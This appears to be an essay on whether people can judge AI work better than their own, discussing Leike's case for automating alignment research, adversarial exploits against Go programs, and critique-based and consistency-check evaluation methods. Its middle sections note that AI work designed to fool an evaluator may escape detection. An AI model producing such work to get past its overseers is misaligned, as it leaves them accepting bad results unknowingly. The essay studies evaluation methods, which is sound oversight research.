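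The conversation came out early in 2026, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker could confirm the answer, but no program can confirm that the question was worth asking. Mathematicians learned its value over more than a century, as they discovered how many other results depended on it. If a computer generated an equally deep conjecture tonight, people might need decades to recognize its depth.

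Hassabis and Manyika also discuss a test that would make posing easier to score. Hassabis suggests training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says current systems clearly could not. The test is clever because physicists already know what a good answer looks like. But a system that proposed a different theory of equal merit might fail, and the test works only for ideas already recognised as important.

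Hassabis may be right that AI is much worse at posing problems than at solving them. But the absence of great machine-made questions so far is weak evidence for this, because people would see few of them for at least some years even if he were wrong.

### Can people judge work better than their own?

The makeup of the list matters most to people who expect AI to do work that humans must then approve, such as alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that AI could do much of this research because people would only have to evaluate it, and "evaluation is easier than generation".

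Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, took some of his evidence from games. Spectators can tell who is ahead at football or StarCraft even though they could never play at that level. Go programs and AlphaFold seem to support the same argument, since people have had little trouble scoring them even though no human can match them.

Another of Leike's examples is peer review at the NeurIPS conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper. Committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still have agreed 62.5 per cent of the time. The real committees did better than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that they chose the best research.

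Games are a poor sample of work in general, which weakens the argument from games. Leike writes that any game worth watching must be easy to judge, because otherwise the audience couldn't follow it. People therefore selected games that are easy to judge, and AI researchers then selected again by preferring problems with a clear score.

The mathematical version of the argument has the same difficulty. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the conjecture does not imply anything about how many of the problems people care about are in NP.

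In the invented example, the record includes only successes that people managed to evaluate. People recognised only 18.8 of the 28 actual successes, or 67 per cent. If researchers had attempted half of the problems of each kind, people would have recognised 22 of 60, or 37 per cent. In both cases, someone who read only the list would see a recognition rate of 100 per cent.

Lotfi and colleagues raise a similar objection about safety. They accept that better benchmark scores accompanied real progress in AI capabilities, but say nobody has shown the same for safety or alignment.

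Researchers have also long disagreed about how easy checking is in general. Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, guesses that his outlook differs from Paul Christiano's mainly because Christiano thinks that checking solutions is usually easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a great deal of work to other people or to machines, but otherwise they may keep accepting bad work without knowing it.

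Even the Go programs had been tested less thoroughly than their results suggested. Researchers found strategies that reliably beat some of the strongest programs, which had looked far better than any human. David Wu, who developed one of them, KataGo, told Scientific American that such programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Every game was scored correctly, but the results were still misleading because ordinary opponents weren't searching for a weakness. Leike also mentions these exploits and accepts that work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge.

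### Checking one alleged mistake

The examples still show that people can sometimes evaluate a system that outperforms them, but they don't show how often. A more ambitious reply is that people don't need to judge a whole piece of work if they can judge a specific complaint about it.

Wei's example is Instagram, which took engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can't see whether the site has a security hole that would let a thief steal passwords, and an engineer might search for months without finding one. But if someone reports a hole, the engineer can check the report by trying it.

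Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a test of AI models on this principle.

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. If another model shows that the question is faulty or the answer wrong, the organisers discard the question.
2. A second model answers the question.
3. The first model either accepts that answer or points to a particular fault and gives evidence, such as a counterexample.
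4. A panel of other models votes on the complaint. If they disagree, a person decides whether that one complaint is valid.

An answer counts as correct if it survives. The person only has to decide whether, say, line 212 of a 50-page proof follows from line 211.

The method also estimates how hard each question is without asking anyone to rate it. Marro and colleagues treat each attempt as a game between a model and a question, and calculate ratings for both from the results, as chess rating systems do for players. They tested this on eight models in mathematics. The rankings were stable, agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks, and stayed consistent when weaker models did the human's job.

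That last result is the most encouraging, because it suggests that a judge can be much weaker than the systems it judges. But while a valid complaint proves that an answer is wrong, an answer that survives may still contain a mistake that no critic found. Marro and colleagues also say that the method suits fields in which a wrong answer contains an error somebody can check on its own, and they name subjective evaluation as an exception. A plan for reforming a health service may be bad because it gives too little weight to something that matters, even if every sentence in it is true.

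*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes another way to find mistakes without knowing the right answer, by checking whether a program's answers are consistent with each other. The paper applies this to chess positions and forecasts. If a program gives an event a 40 per cent chance of happening by 2030 and a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2031, at least one number must be wrong. But consistent answers can still be badly wrong, and this method would miss those mistakes.

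Whether all this is enough for alignment research depends on which part of it the AI is doing. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts are easier to evaluate than others. An experiment with a measurable result is presumably easier to evaluate than an argument about how a future system would behave.

Marro and colleagues tested their method in mathematics, where many errors can be checked and there are other benchmarks to compare their rankings against. They had little choice, because a new way of judging needs some known answers to show that it works. Researchers could get closer to the hard cases by using questions that still have checkable answers, but whose answers nobody knows at the time of judging. For example, they could ask people to judge an AI's diagnoses with the help of critic models, seal the verdicts, and compare them with biopsies a year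 later.
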